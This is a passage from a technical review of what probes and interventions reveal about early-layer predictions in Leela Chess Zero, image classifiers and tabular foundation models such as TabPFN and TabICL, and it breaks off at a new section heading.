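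Calculation contributed to at least some of the early solutions, though others may owe more to a bias towards attacking moves. The earlier layers rank such moves higher than the late layers do, and a bias towards checks and captures will solve some sacrifice puzzles without any calculation. The evidence for calculation is that probes could identify the third move of the solution from the hidden states in forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers also cut a single attention link that carries information about this third move back to the first, using forgotten puzzles where the correct move was still on top at layer 13 and another test had shown signs of look-ahead. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the correct move was then no longer on top.

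The training objective doesn't explain the discarded moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. They attribute the discarded moves to a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but fails in these unusual positions. To test this, they shifted the hidden state after layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles. In the original 10,000, the altered network solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect may be bolder play, which suits puzzles.

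Removing Leela's last layer would not improve it, because a player using layer 13 is 600 points weaker in complete games, even though it finds many of the solutions that the full network loses.

### Earlier layers on changed data

Image classifiers can also have a preference that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), Uselis and Oh tested this with linear probes on frozen networks, mostly convolutional ones. OOD (out-of-distribution) data differ systematically from the training data.

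Three of their datasets contain misleading cues. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds in the training pictures appear in front of water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The researchers trained the probes on the original training data and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results:

| Dataset | Probe on the last hidden layer | Probe on the best earlier layer |
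|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces, several misleading cues) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains are large, but the comparison somewhat favours the earlier layers because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled validation pictures from the changed data. Someone facing an unexpected change would not have these pictures. The best layer also differed between datasets.

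The gains were much smaller for other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10 pictures with noise or other distortions, the best earlier layer was 2 to 5 percentage points better on average, depending on the network. On four sets of unusual ImageNet pictures, such as silhouettes, the average gain was between 0.3 and about 2 points.

A probe on an earlier layer can do better than one on the last layer because the last layer has lost useful information, or because its probe learns the wrong rule. On Waterbirds, the wrong rule seems to be mainly responsible. When the probes could train on labelled pictures from the changed data, the last hidden layer reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. The last layer still contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but the original training pictures had led the probe to use it badly. On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer kept a lead of 6.3 points even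 with the new labels, so some information had probably become harder to extract from the last layer. For vision transformers, the differences in this kind of test ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

Uselis and Oh also measured distances between hidden states. For each group, they divided the average distance between training and test pictures by the average distance among the training pictures. The ratio is 1 if test pictures are as far from the training pictures, on average, as the training pictures are from one another. For small groups in the two face datasets, the ratio was much further from 1 at the last hidden layer than at earlier ones. This could happen if the late layers had memorised the few training examples from these groups instead of learning something that applies to new ones.

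The steady improvement in Alain and Bengio's probes is consistent with these findings, because they tested a network on the task it was trained for. Odonnat and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study that found the last layer was best in most vision transformers. That study used only ImageNet, which was part of those models' pretraining data.

In their larger study, Odonnat and colleagues found that choosing the best place to probe helped more on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a probe that is already 99.6% accurate on flowers can hardly improve. But the best layer also moved earlier as they distorted the same CIFAR-10 pictures more strongly. The limit on accuracy doesn't explain this shift, so it is better evidence that the last layers perform worse on unfamiliar data.

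## Tabular foundation models: accuracy and ROC AUC after each layer

In several tabular foundation models, a usable prediction appears well before the halfway point, even though the model gets a new task with every table. In a single pass, its layers have to use the support rows to work out how the columns relate to the label, then apply that relationship to the query rows. This seems to make an early prediction harder than in an image classifier, which has the same classes for every picture and already learned them in training.

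### A query row's path through TabPFN

Most of the detailed results concern the second version of TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Suppose a hospital's table has 100 patients with a known diagnosis, five measurements for each, and one new patient. As Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) describe in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, the model first turns categories into numbers and normalises the columns. It then converts every cell into a vector, including the diagnosis, and adds a small signal that tells the columns apart. The new patient has no diagnosis, so the model puts a dummy label in that cell. The result is a grid of 101 rows and six columns with 192 numbers per cell, or 116,352 numbers in total. (The real model can also combine two columns in one cell, which this example ignores.)

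Each of the 12 blocks has two attention steps and a feed-forward step. In attention between columns, a cell receives information from the other cells in its row, so the new patient's diagnosis cell receives that patient's measurements. In attention between rows, a cell receives information from other cells in its column. The other patients' diagnosis cells contain their diagnoses and, after some attention between columns, their measurements, so attention between rows can compare the new patient with them.

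After the last block, the head computes logits from only the 192 numbers in the new patient's diagnosis cell. To get an earlier prediction, researchers give a head the numbers that cell held after an earlier block. Before the first block, this cell is identical for every new patient, so all of them get the same prediction and the ROC AUC is exactly 0.5.

The first TabPFN and TabICL represent each query row as a single vector, which the head reads. TabICL builds these vectors with six smaller transformer blocks before the 12 blocks that researchers count. Its "layer 1" therefore comes after a good deal of processing, which makes layer numbers hard to compare between models.

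### Layer 5 and layer 12

Küken and colleagues measured ROC AUC after each layer of the second TabPFN on the 34 datasets of PMLBmini, a collection of small two-class tasks with 32 to 500 rows. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the rows serves once as the query rows. With the original head, the early layers did better than chance but usually much worse than the complete model. The retrained heads did far better, and from about layer 5 their average ROC AUC matched the final layer's.

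The match is approximate. In a further experiment, the model stopped as soon as its predictions were confident enough. On 17 of the 34 datasets it stopped at layer 5 under the loosest setting and ran all 12 layers under the strictest, which allows a direct comparison. The average ROC AUC over these 17 datasets is 0.837 at layer 5 and 0.849 at layer 12, and layer 5 did better on six of them. The same comparison is possible for two of five larger datasets, shown at the bottom of this table:

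| Dataset | Rows | ROC AUC at layer 5 | ROC AUC at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hepatitis | 155 | 0.879 | 0.856 |
| heart-statlog | 270 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| colic | 368 | 0.869 | 0.901 |
| lupus | 87 | 0.728 | 0.820 |
| ada | 4,147 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| phoneme | 5,404 | 0.877 | 0.969 |

Many of the differences on the small tables could be noise. The lupus data has 87 rows, so each fold has about nine query rows, and ROC AUC varied by around 0.2 between folds. On phoneme it varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 and was still only 0.890 at layer 6, so the later layers clearly helped there. The heads may partly explain the low early scores, since Küken and colleagues trained them only on much smaller tables.

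An average over datasets also hides tasks that need more depth. The smallest dataset, parity5, contains all 32 combinations of five yes/no features, and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one feature changes the label, so the rows most similar to a query row have the opposite label. ROC AUC was 0.725 when the model stopped after 5.3 layers on average, 0.950 after 7.1 and 1.000 after 9.4. These figures are rough because each fold has only three or four query rows, but mux6 shows the same pattern. Two of its features determine which of the other four gives the label, and ROC AUC rose from 0.904 after 5.9 layers to 1.000 after 11.4. On prnn_crabs, an easier task of predicting a label from crab measurements, ROC AUC was already 0.999 at layer 5.

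### Why the original head works later

If a retrained head can predict the answer from layer 5, the hidden states there must already contain it in a form that the original head can't use. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar studied this in the second TabPFN, using arithmetic tasks with known rules. One was a linear relationship, z = αx + βy, and another was z = a·b + c. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states after each layer and measured R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for. For both tasks, R² was already very high at layer 5. With the logit lens, the predictions reached the true answer only around layer 8, and layer 7 seemed to be critical for the change.

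Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model computes the answer early and then uses several layers to convert it into the head's format. The first part of this conclusion is less certain, because probes could also recover a, b, c and the product a·b from the same cell at layer 5. If linear probes can recover a·b and c separately, a linear probe can also recover their sum, whether or not the network has added them. The layer-5 result therefore shows that the network had multiplied a and b, but the probe may have added c.

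They also probed for the coefficients α and β. A single probe failed across many separate tables with different coefficients. It succeeded when they combined the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, but it may only have learned to recognise the groups. So the model apparently doesn't represent a coefficient in the same place for every table. The predicted label is different, because one retrained head works at layer 5 for all the tables in PMLBmini.

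Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found a much later start in the same model. They fitted probes to the support rows and tested them on the query rows of 49 datasets, counting the blocks from 0:

| Block | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the probe | 31% | 29% | 52% | 46% | 47% | 78% | 80% | 60% |

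For most of the network, the probes were less accurate than always choosing the most common class, which would be right about 50% of the time. The probes probably learned to read the support rows' own labels, which doesn't help with query rows until the network represents their predicted labels in the same form. If so, the jump at block 9 reflects a change of format, and the earlier blocks may already have contained information about the answer.

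Block 9 also has the most concentrated attention between rows. On average, the largest attention weight from a query row to a support row was 0.925. Biloš and colleagues used these weights to let the support rows vote on the label:

p(c) = (1/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ · [yᵢ = c],

where αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the weight that attention head h gives to support row i, H is the number of attention heads, and the bracket is 1 if the row has label c and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this vote and the model's own probabilities was 0.89 on average, and votes taken from earlier blocks agreed much less. So the tenth block seems to look up the labels of a few relevant support rows. It can't be the first to pass on label information, though, because a retrained head reads nothing but the query row's own cell and already does well at layer 5.

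Biloš and colleagues found the peak one block earlier in the version of the model that predicts numbers, close to where the logit lens began to work for Gupta and colleagues. The three studies are therefore reasonably consistent for the second TabPFN. A suitably trained reader can recover most of the answer at about layer 5, and somewhere between layers 7 and 10 the answer takes on the form that the original head requires.

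### Six models compared

Balef and colleagues extended these measurements in 2026 to the first TabPFN, TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and two LimiX models. They used the same 34 small datasets and 15 larger two-class tasks from the TabArena benchmark, with up to 10,000 rows per table. The tasks include predicting whether bank customers will close their accounts and whether blood donors will return. The results were broadly the same on six TabArena tasks with more than two classes and six with a numerical target.

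In normal use, these models often average their predictions over several shuffled or rescaled versions of the table. Balef and colleagues used only one version, which makes it easier to follow a single pass through the layers. Averaging could smooth out an early layer's errors when those errors differ between versions, so the depths they found may not hold exactly in normal use.

They first measured how far apart the classes are at each layer, using the difference between two average distances:

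separation gap = (distance between rows of different classes) − (distance between rows of the same class).

The gap is 0.4 if two patients with different diagnoses are 0.6 apart on average and two with the same diagnosis are 0.2 apart. It generally grew with depth in all six models, though not steadily. In the second TabPFN it jumped at layer 5, about where the retrained heads begin to do well. The vectors for the features tended to separate slightly before the vectors for the label, which suggests that the models first find features that distinguish the classes and then use them to predict the label. Because the gap measures only distance, it can miss classes that a layer has separated in a more complicated way.

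Neighbouring layers usually had similar hidden states. In four of the models, the layers formed clear blocks, with hidden states changing gradually within a block and more between blocks. TabICL and the first TabPFN had no such blocks.

Balef and colleagues also tested each probe on layers other than the one it was fitted on. Probes worked better on layers after their own than on layers before it. Suppose the third layer separates ill from healthy patients by the first number in the hidden state, and the eighth keeps this number but adds a second that helps with unclear cases. A probe fitted at the third layer still works at the eighth, but one fitted at the eighth also relies on the second number, which isn't yet informative at the third. A constant shift in the scores can't explain the difference between the two directions, because ROC AUC ignores such shifts.

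Balef and colleagues infer that each layer adds new features and keeps the old ones. In earlier experiments on the TabArena tasks, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025, *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*) found this pattern strongest in the second version of TabPFN, limited to the early layers in the first version, and weakest in TabICL.

The retrained heads did well at an early layer in all six models. Their ROC AUC usually rose abruptly and then changed little, although in TabPFN-2.5 it continued to improve in small steps. TabICL and LimiX-2M process the columns more thoroughly before the first counted layer, so their early layers had less left to compute. Biloš and colleagues found an extreme case in TabICLv2, TabICL's successor. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier on the hidden states after the first of its 12 main blocks was 82.4% accurate,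 compared with 86.4% for the complete model.

How much retraining helps also depends on the model. In the 2025 experiments, the original heads of TabICL and the first TabPFN lost fairly little performance when applied to earlier layers, while the second TabPFN needed retrained heads. Based on their normalisation alone, one would expect the opposite for the two TabPFNs. Something else about the second model's hidden states must make them unsuitable for its head, possibly the late change of format that Biloš and colleagues observed.

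### High ROC AUC with low balanced accuracy

From the middle layers on, the original head's ROC AUC was about as high as the retrained heads'. Its balanced accuracy stayed much lower and often rose sharply only near the last layer. At these layers, the original head ranks the cases about as well as a retrained one but puts many on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold.

The order of these two improvements results partly from how the measures are defined. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under it. The 0.5 threshold gives one point on this curve. The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) to that point and on to (1, 1) equals the balanced accuracy.

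Unless the ROC curve has dents, it lies on or above these lines, so balanced accuracy can't exceed ROC AUC and could hardly have reached a high level before ROC AUC did. The retrained heads' much higher balanced accuracy is more informative.

Balef and colleagues conclude that the last layers correct poor calibration. But two heads with the same ROC AUC can also differ in their rankings, as in this example with four positive (P) and four negative (N) cases, listed from the highest score to the lowest:

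| Head | Ranking | ROC AUC | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P P P N N N N P | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B | P P N N P P N N | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In both, the positive case scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs. But no threshold makes head B as good as head A, and recalibration wouldn't help because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. One could test the explanation by fitting a single constant on some of the labelled rows, adding it to the original head's log-odds at a middle layer, and checking whether balanced accuracy catches up. Balef and colleagues measured ROC AUC, balanced accuracy and entropy, none of which compares the predicted probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes occur.

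Regression tasks gave a similar result. In the four models that support them, Spearman's rank correlation levelled off while RMSE continued to fall, which Balef and colleagues also attribute to calibration. But the order of the predictions can change even when the rank correlation stays the same. The two metrics also weight errors differently. In a table of house prices, for example, large errors on a few very expensive houses can dominate the RMSE but have little effect on the rank correlation. The last layers could therefore be correcting individual predictions as well as improving calibration.

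Newer evidence from another model supports the calibration reading for the last layers, but not for everything after the early ones. In October 2026, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3 in *When Does Depth Help?*. The head of this model works much like the vote described above. It compares the query row's state with those of the support rows and adds up the weights for each label, so researchers can apply it to the states from any of the 24 main layers. Gong and colleagues compared it with a new linear classifier for each layer, which they fitted to half of the query rows and tested on the other half. These are the average results on 72 datasets:

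| Measure | After the 3rd layer | After the 24th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original head | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy of the new classifier | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Log loss of the original head | 0.490 | 0.284 |

Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the head gave to the correct class. The decrease means that the geometric mean of p rose from 61% to 75%. The new classifiers' log loss showed no clear change, as one would expect if depth mainly helped the original head. But their accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, about half of the original head's 7.0, and better agreement with the head can't explain those 3.4 points.

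The gain came mostly from the first two thirds of the network. When small neural networks were used as probes, accuracy rose by 2.8 points up to the tenth layer, 1.5 points over the next eight layers and 0.5 points over the last six, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden states kept changing, however. Gong and colleagues averaged the support rows of each class at every layer and compared each query row with these averages, using 105 datasets with three or more classes. Over the last three layers, the gap in similarity between the most similar class and the second most similar grew by two thirds, from 0.147 to 0.247, but the share of query rows most similar to the correct class rose only from 73.9% to 77.0%. So the last layers of TabPFN-3 mostly widen the gaps between classes that the model has already ranked.

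In the second TabPFN, ROC AUC on the phoneme dataset rose by 0.08 between layers 6 and 12. A change in calibration alone can't raise ROC AUC, so late layers sometimes do more than calibrate. An average over dozens of datasets would hardly show this gain if most of the others had stopped improving.

At the middle layers, retrained heads make better decisions than the original head from the same hidden states. The original head does worse because these states differ in form from those it received in training. "Calibration" can also suggest that the network is working out how certain it should be, but the retrained heads' results are evidence against this for the middle layers.

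### The four proposed stages

Balef and colleagues combine their results into four stages, adapted from a scheme that other researchers proposed for language models:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mapping | Convert the encoded table into a form that later layers can use | Retrained heads do poorly here. Skipping early layers does the most damage, but less in TabICL and LimiX-2M |
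| Feature engineering and labelling | Build features that separate the classes and form the predicted labels | The separation gap grows, and the retrained heads improve sharply |
| Prediction ensembling | Convert the predicted labels into the original head's format | The retrained heads have levelled off, but the original head still improves |
| Prediction calibration | Adjust the probabilities that the original head gives | ROC AUC is already high, but balanced accuracy jumps and entropy still changes |

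The stages can overlap, and not every model has all of them. The latent mapping stage is short in models with a more elaborate encoder, and only the second version of TabPFN and TabPFN-2.5 clearly have an ensembling stage.

The evidence for a change between the first two stages and the last two is stronger than the evidence for each separate stage. The performance of the retrained heads levels off at a fairly definite depth, and the results of Gupta and colleagues and of Biloš and colleagues suggest a similar change in the second TabPFN. The name "prediction ensembling" implies that the layers combine several predictions, but the measurements show only that the states become easier for the original head to decode, which also happens during prediction calibration. A single long adjustment of the states to the original head could produce both stages, because ROC AUC would improve as soon as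 the cases were in the right order, while balanced accuracy would improve only once their scores had moved to the correct side of the threshold.

The second stage may also start earlier than it appears to, because the artificial tables used to train the heads may not have suited every model.

### Rows that need the later layers

The stages describe an average over many rows, but predictions for rows in the same table can settle at very different layers. Gong and colleagues tracked the original head's top answer through all 24 layers of TabPFN-3 for 105,801 query rows from 272 datasets. For 72% of the rows, the answer changed at most once and was final by the tenth layer. For another 16%, the answer at the tenth layer matched the final one but had changed more than once along the way. For the remaining 12%, the answer at the tenth layer differed from the final one, and for about 7% it still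 differed at the fourteenth.

Answers settled later on difficult datasets. In the easiest third of datasets, 86% of the rows belonged to the early and stable group, compared with 54% in the hardest third. The rank correlation between a dataset's error rate and its average settling depth was 0.78. When Gong and colleagues measured difficulty relative to a baseline that always predicts the most common class, the correlation fell to 0.36. The first correlation is probably higher partly because some tables have one very common class, and a head that always predicts that class makes few errors and settles at once.

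Within a dataset, the answer for a row tended to settle earlier when the row was closer to its own class than to another. For each query row, Gong and colleagues divided the distance to the nearest row of another class by the distance to the nearest row of its own class, using the original columns. A ratio below 1 means the closest row has a different label. The median was 1.52 for rows whose answer settled early and 0.81 for the small group whose answer was different at the tenth, fourteenth and last layers.

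Rows with a low ratio gained more accuracy between the tenth and the last layer, even though the later layers corrected a smaller share of their errors. This is possible because these rows had more errors to begin with. For example, if the tenth layer gets 40 of 100 low-ratio rows wrong, and later layers correct ten of them but make two correct predictions wrong, accuracy rises by eight points. If the tenth layer gets only four of 100 high-ratio rows wrong and later layers correct two, accuracy rises by two points, although they corrected half of the errors instead of a quarter.

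## Whether the network relies on an early prediction

Later layers might not use a correct answer that can be read from an early layer. The answer may be in a form that only a new classifier can extract, or in the form that the network's own head reads, but neither case shows that the final output depends on it.

Suppose a small network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and at a middle layer its hidden state has three numbers, all 1 for cats and all −1 for dogs. One more block adds three times the third number to the first, and the head answers "cat" if the first number is then positive. Reversing one number at the middle layer for a picture of a cat has these effects:

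| Number reversed | First number after the last block | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 = 4 | cat |
| First | −1 + 3 = 2 | cat |
| Second | 1 + 3 = 4 | cat |
| Third | 1 − 3 = −2 | dog |

A probe could extract the class from any of the three numbers, and the unchanged head could read it from the first. But only reversing the third number changes the final answer.

A probe's accuracy on new data is evidence only that the answer can be extracted. If the network's unchanged output head also gets the answer right, the answer is already in the head's format. To find out whether later layers use it, researchers have to change the part of the state that carries the prediction, leave the rest alone and see what happens to the output. Sandmann and colleagues did this in Leela Chess Zero by cutting a single attention link.

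Replacing the whole state is much less informative. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the support labels given to the second TabPFN, which lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 49.7%. They then inserted the intact states after block 0, 5 or 9, and accuracy recovered completely each time. Accuracy would recover whatever those blocks did, as long as the inserted states contained everything the later blocks used.

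### Probe scores and the patches that matter

Vilas and colleagues tested whether probe scores show what a vision transformer uses. In some inner layers of ViT-B/32, their probes classified pictures more accurately than the network's own class matrix did. They then ordered each picture's patches by how highly the probes ranked the correct class, removed the patches one by one and measured the network's accuracy.

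If the probe scores reflected relevance, removing the lowest-scoring patches first should reduce accuracy slowly, and removing the highest-scoring patches first should reduce it quickly. The gradient-based maps of Vilas and colleagues, which estimate how much the class token would gain from attending more to a patch, showed this pattern. The area under the accuracy curve was 83.6% when they removed the least important patches first and 41.3% when they removed the most important first. The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered.

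This can happen in at least two ways. The class token may not attend to a patch from which a probe can extract "zebra". Or twenty patches may all encode "zebra", so that removing any one of them has little effect on the output even if the network normally uses them all.

The comparison also favours the gradient maps, because they account for the class token's attention and the probes do not. A closer comparison would have ranked the patches by the scores that the unchanged head gives them. Those scores could also fail, since in the inverted networks that Schaffer and colleagues found, the head scores the object's class higher on the background than on the object.

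### Information in the wrong form

Biloš and colleagues damaged a network and compared two probes to separate extractable information from usable information. They fitted one probe before the damage and kept it unchanged, and fitted the other to the damaged states.

The clearest result comes from TabICLv2, which first compresses each table row into one vector and then compares the rows in its 12 main blocks. Biloš and colleagues switched off the last block of the column-processing network and probed the states entering the main blocks. A new probe trained on the altered states was 75.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% in the intact model. The original probe, trained on the intact model, fell to 55.5%, and the full model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. The states still contained most of the information, but the main blocks could no longer use it properly.

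An experiment on the second TabPFN switched off the feed-forward step of one block at a time, with probes placed after block 9 (the tenth of 12, counting from 0). Without the step in block 9, the probe trained before the change lost 32.9 points on 49 datasets. A probe trained after the change lost only 6.3 points, on a smaller set of 11 datasets. So this step seems mainly to change the form of the information.

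Biloš and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about block 0, which they think sets up a coordinate system for the later blocks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Without that block's feed-forward step, the old probe lost 37.6 points and a newly fitted one lost about 40, so refitting did not help. Much of the information may have been missing by block 9, or it may have been there in a form that no linear probe could extract.

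### Skipping, repeating and swapping layers

Balef and colleagues skipped a layer, ran it twice or swapped it with another in six tabular models, without retraining them, and measured the ROC AUC of the final output. Skipping a layer shows how much the rest of the network depends on it. Repeating a layer tests whether all the layers perform much the same refinement, in which case running one again should help. Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters.

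Skipping an early layer did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one usually did little or none. The harm was smaller in TabICL and LimiX-2M, whose early layers have less left to compute. When the target was a number, skipping the last layer of the TabPFN models also did harm. Balef and colleagues suggest that this is because the head must then select from up to 5,000 narrow ranges of values.

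Repeating certain layers slightly improved LimiX-16M and the first TabPFN. Swapping layers generally lowered performance, especially in the second TabPFN, and did so more than in language models. The layers are therefore not interchangeable, though their work may overlap. Gong and colleagues found the same in TabPFN-3, where performance fell on average when they reordered the blocks or replaced different blocks with repetitions of a single one.

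Skipping one layer at a time can understate how much the layers matter together. Suppose the correct class needs at least 2 extra points on its logit to come first, and two layers each add 3. Skipping either layer leaves the prediction correct, but skipping both makes it wrong. In TabICLv2, switching off any one of the 12 main blocks lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But when Biloš and colleagues made every query row attend equally to all support rows in all 12 blocks, accuracy fell by 29 points, to well below the 81.2% that a probe achieved on the states entering those blocks.

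Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, removed many layers at once. In eight tabular models, they replaced a run of consecutive blocks with a single linear map,

h_after ≈ h_before · W + b,

and left the remaining blocks and the head unchanged. They fitted W and b for each table, using the hidden states of at most 500 rows and no labels beyond those the model already receives in its support rows. For models that keep a separate vector for every cell, they fitted a separate map for each column.

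Replacing half of the blocks with a linear map lowered the median ROC AUC by at most 0.002 in every model. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only one block and dropped the others without a map, most models performed far worse, some of them at chance level. When a map replaced the dropped blocks, TabPFN-3 lost almost nothing, while the second TabPFN lost 0.101 on average. So the blocks contribute something, but a linear map can often reproduce their contribution for a given table.

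The original computation may still have been necessary, because Cannistraci and Vogt fitted the map to states that the skipped blocks produced when the full network ran on the table. The map can therefore store information that those blocks computed about that particular table. However, a TabICL map fitted on one collection of clinical records also worked on another, with a loss of 0.004, compared with 0.003 for a map fitted on the second collection. Maps transferred less well between tables with different columns. The largest average loss with a single block, 0.128 across six of the models, was on monks-2, an artificial dataset whose label follows a logical rule.

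Their results for the second TabPFN also show why the form of an answer matters. When they replaced one block at a time, only the first was critical. But when they kept only one block, performance fell by 0.281 with the first and by only 0.071 with the last, because the last block produces states in a form that suits the head.

How much a layer changes the hidden state does not reliably indicate its importance. TabICL's last block, for example, produces states unlike those of any other block, yet a linear map can replace it.

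Which layers matter can also depend on the task. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports interventions on single attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, using two artificial datasets with numerical targets. One head mattered two to five times as much as the others at its peak layer, but that layer differed between the two tasks.

### Recovery after a skipped layer

A network can still perform well without a layer, either because later layers compensate for the loss (self-repair) or because the layer contributed little. To tell these apart, Balef and colleagues skipped one layer and used the retrained heads to measure performance after each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped and then recovered, most clearly in the second TabPFN. When they skipped the first layer, performance generally did not recover. They conclude that the later layers repair the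 damage and that their functions overlap.

The retrained heads complicate this conclusion. Each head was trained on states that included the updates of all earlier layers, and skipping a layer removes one of those updates. Part of the drop may occur only because the head can't read the altered state. Performance could then recover at later layers even if no layer changes what it does.

A stricter definition, used in research on language models, compares two effects of removing a layer. The direct effect is the change in the output when all later layers keep the updates they computed in the intact network. The total effect is the change when they can respond to the loss. Suppose the correct class normally has a logit 3 points above the wrong one:

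| Role of the removed layer | Lead with later updates fixed | Lead with later layers free to respond | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers compensate for it | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| It is redundant | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layers need its output | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Self-repair requires a clear direct effect and a smaller total effect. By this standard, LimiX-2M, TabICL and two other tabular models, Mitra and TabFM, show little sign of it. Across 15 two-class tables, 11% of layer-table combinations count as self-repair in LimiX-2M, and at most 2% do in each of the other three models. Redundancy is more common, ranging from 16% of combinations in LimiX-2M to 78% in TabFM.

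These figures don't refute the results of Balef and colleagues, because they cover no TabPFN model and come from a different intervention. That intervention replaces a layer's output with one computed from other data instead of skipping the layer. But the figures make redundancy the more likely explanation for the two models that both tests cover. Many combinations fit neither description, including 73% of those in LimiX-2M.

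### One block used six times

If the layers overlap so much, a network might not need a separate set of weights for each. Balef and colleagues tested this with nanoTabPFN, the small teaching version of TabPFN. They trained one version with six different blocks, one with a single block, and one that runs a single block up to six times:

| Version | Stored blocks | Times a block runs | Parameters | Performance |
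|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 | 3,717,514 | Baseline |
| Looped | 1 | up to 6 | 750,154 | Almost the same |
| Single layer | 1 | 1 | 750,154 | Clearly worse |

The looped version has about a fifth of the parameters of the ordinary version, since it stores a block's 593,472 parameters once instead of six times. It does as much computation, so it saves memory but not time. The results were similar for tables with two classes, several classes or numerical targets.

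This small model therefore needed several rounds of processing, but not six different sets of weights. The single-layer version does worse than the looped one, even though both have the same number of parameters. The experiment supports repeated refinement and is evidence against the idea that the first prediction is good enough.

The looped model's result also does not show that the blocks of an existing model all do the same thing, because two networks can reach similar accuracy, one with repeated steps and the other with specialised ones. The looped block was trained to work on its own output. Blocks in an ordinary model are not, which may be why repeating one block of TabPFN-3 made its predictions worse.

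Cannistraci and Vogt also used nanoTabPFN to test how many layers are needed. A version trained with six layers matched one with twelve, so half of the layers were unnecessary in that setting. They leave open whether this holds for much deeper models, and Balef and colleagues likewise note that their small models perform worse than TabPFN-2.5.

### Similar accuracy, different functions

Biloš and colleagues compared three tabular models with almost the same accuracy and found that they reach their answers differently. They tried to reproduce each model's predictions with two simple rules. One is the vote described earlier, in which support rows count according to the attention they receive from the query row. The other averages the final hidden states of each class's support rows and chooses the class whose average is closest to the query row. These are the accuracies on 49 datasets:

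| Model | Complete model | Attention vote | Closest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second TabPFN | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

The vote reproduces the predictions of TabPFN and Mitra fairly closely but fails for TabICLv2, whose predictions the class averages reproduce almost perfectly. Biloš and colleagues present these rules as descriptions of the models' behaviour, without claiming that the networks carry them out. They also have causal evidence that TabPFN's final output depends on which support rows block 9 attends to. When they gave all support rows equal attention in that block alone, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about the same as always choosing the most common class.

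The models also respond differently to changes in the data. All three were about 88% accurate on 24 datasets. Biloš and colleagues then replaced the values in each column of the support rows with their ranks, which keeps their order but loses the distances between them. Accuracy fell by 8.0 percentage points for the second TabPFN, 10.1 for TabICLv2 and 0.4 for Mitra. Biloš and colleagues attribute Mitra's advantage to its preprocessing, which already converts values to something like ranks. So the difference probably has little to do with how the models form their final answers, but it shows that models with similar accuracy on one kind of data can differ on another.

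Two layers in one model can also reach the same prediction by different methods. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* uses controlled tests on six models to distinguish interpolation between examples from extrapolation by a rule. Suppose the support rows contain the whole numbers from 1 to 10, each with a target twice as large. For a query of 5.5, averaging the targets of the two nearest examples gives 11, and so does the rule "multiply by two". For a query of 20, copying the target of the nearest example, 10, gives 20, while the rule gives 40.

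The study found that early layers tend to behave more like the first method and deeper layers more like the second, and that models with similar predictive performance can differ considerably in this respect. If the same holds within a model, an early layer could match the final layer on query rows that resemble the support rows but do worse on rows outside their range.

This can be compatible with the vote in TabPFN's tenth block, which relies on examples late in the network, because a vote can follow a rule if the network has learned which examples to compare. In parity5, the odd-or-even dataset, a row could attend to other rows with the same parity even if their individual answers differ. Biloš and colleagues found some support for this learned similarity. Distances between the original table rows explained on average 22% of the variation in block 9's attention, and distances between their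 hidden states one block earlier explained 48%.

Two layers can be equally accurate on the same query rows but wrong about different ones, just as layers of the image classifiers were wrong about different pictures. Whether an early layer can replace the final one therefore depends on how often the two agree on individual rows, including rows unlike those in the support set.

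## How far confidence from an early layer can be trusted

When a network is in use, the correct answers are not yet known, so confidence is the main clue to whether an early prediction is right. How far that confidence can be trusted depends on the head that produced it and the data used to train that head.

### The unchanged head on early states

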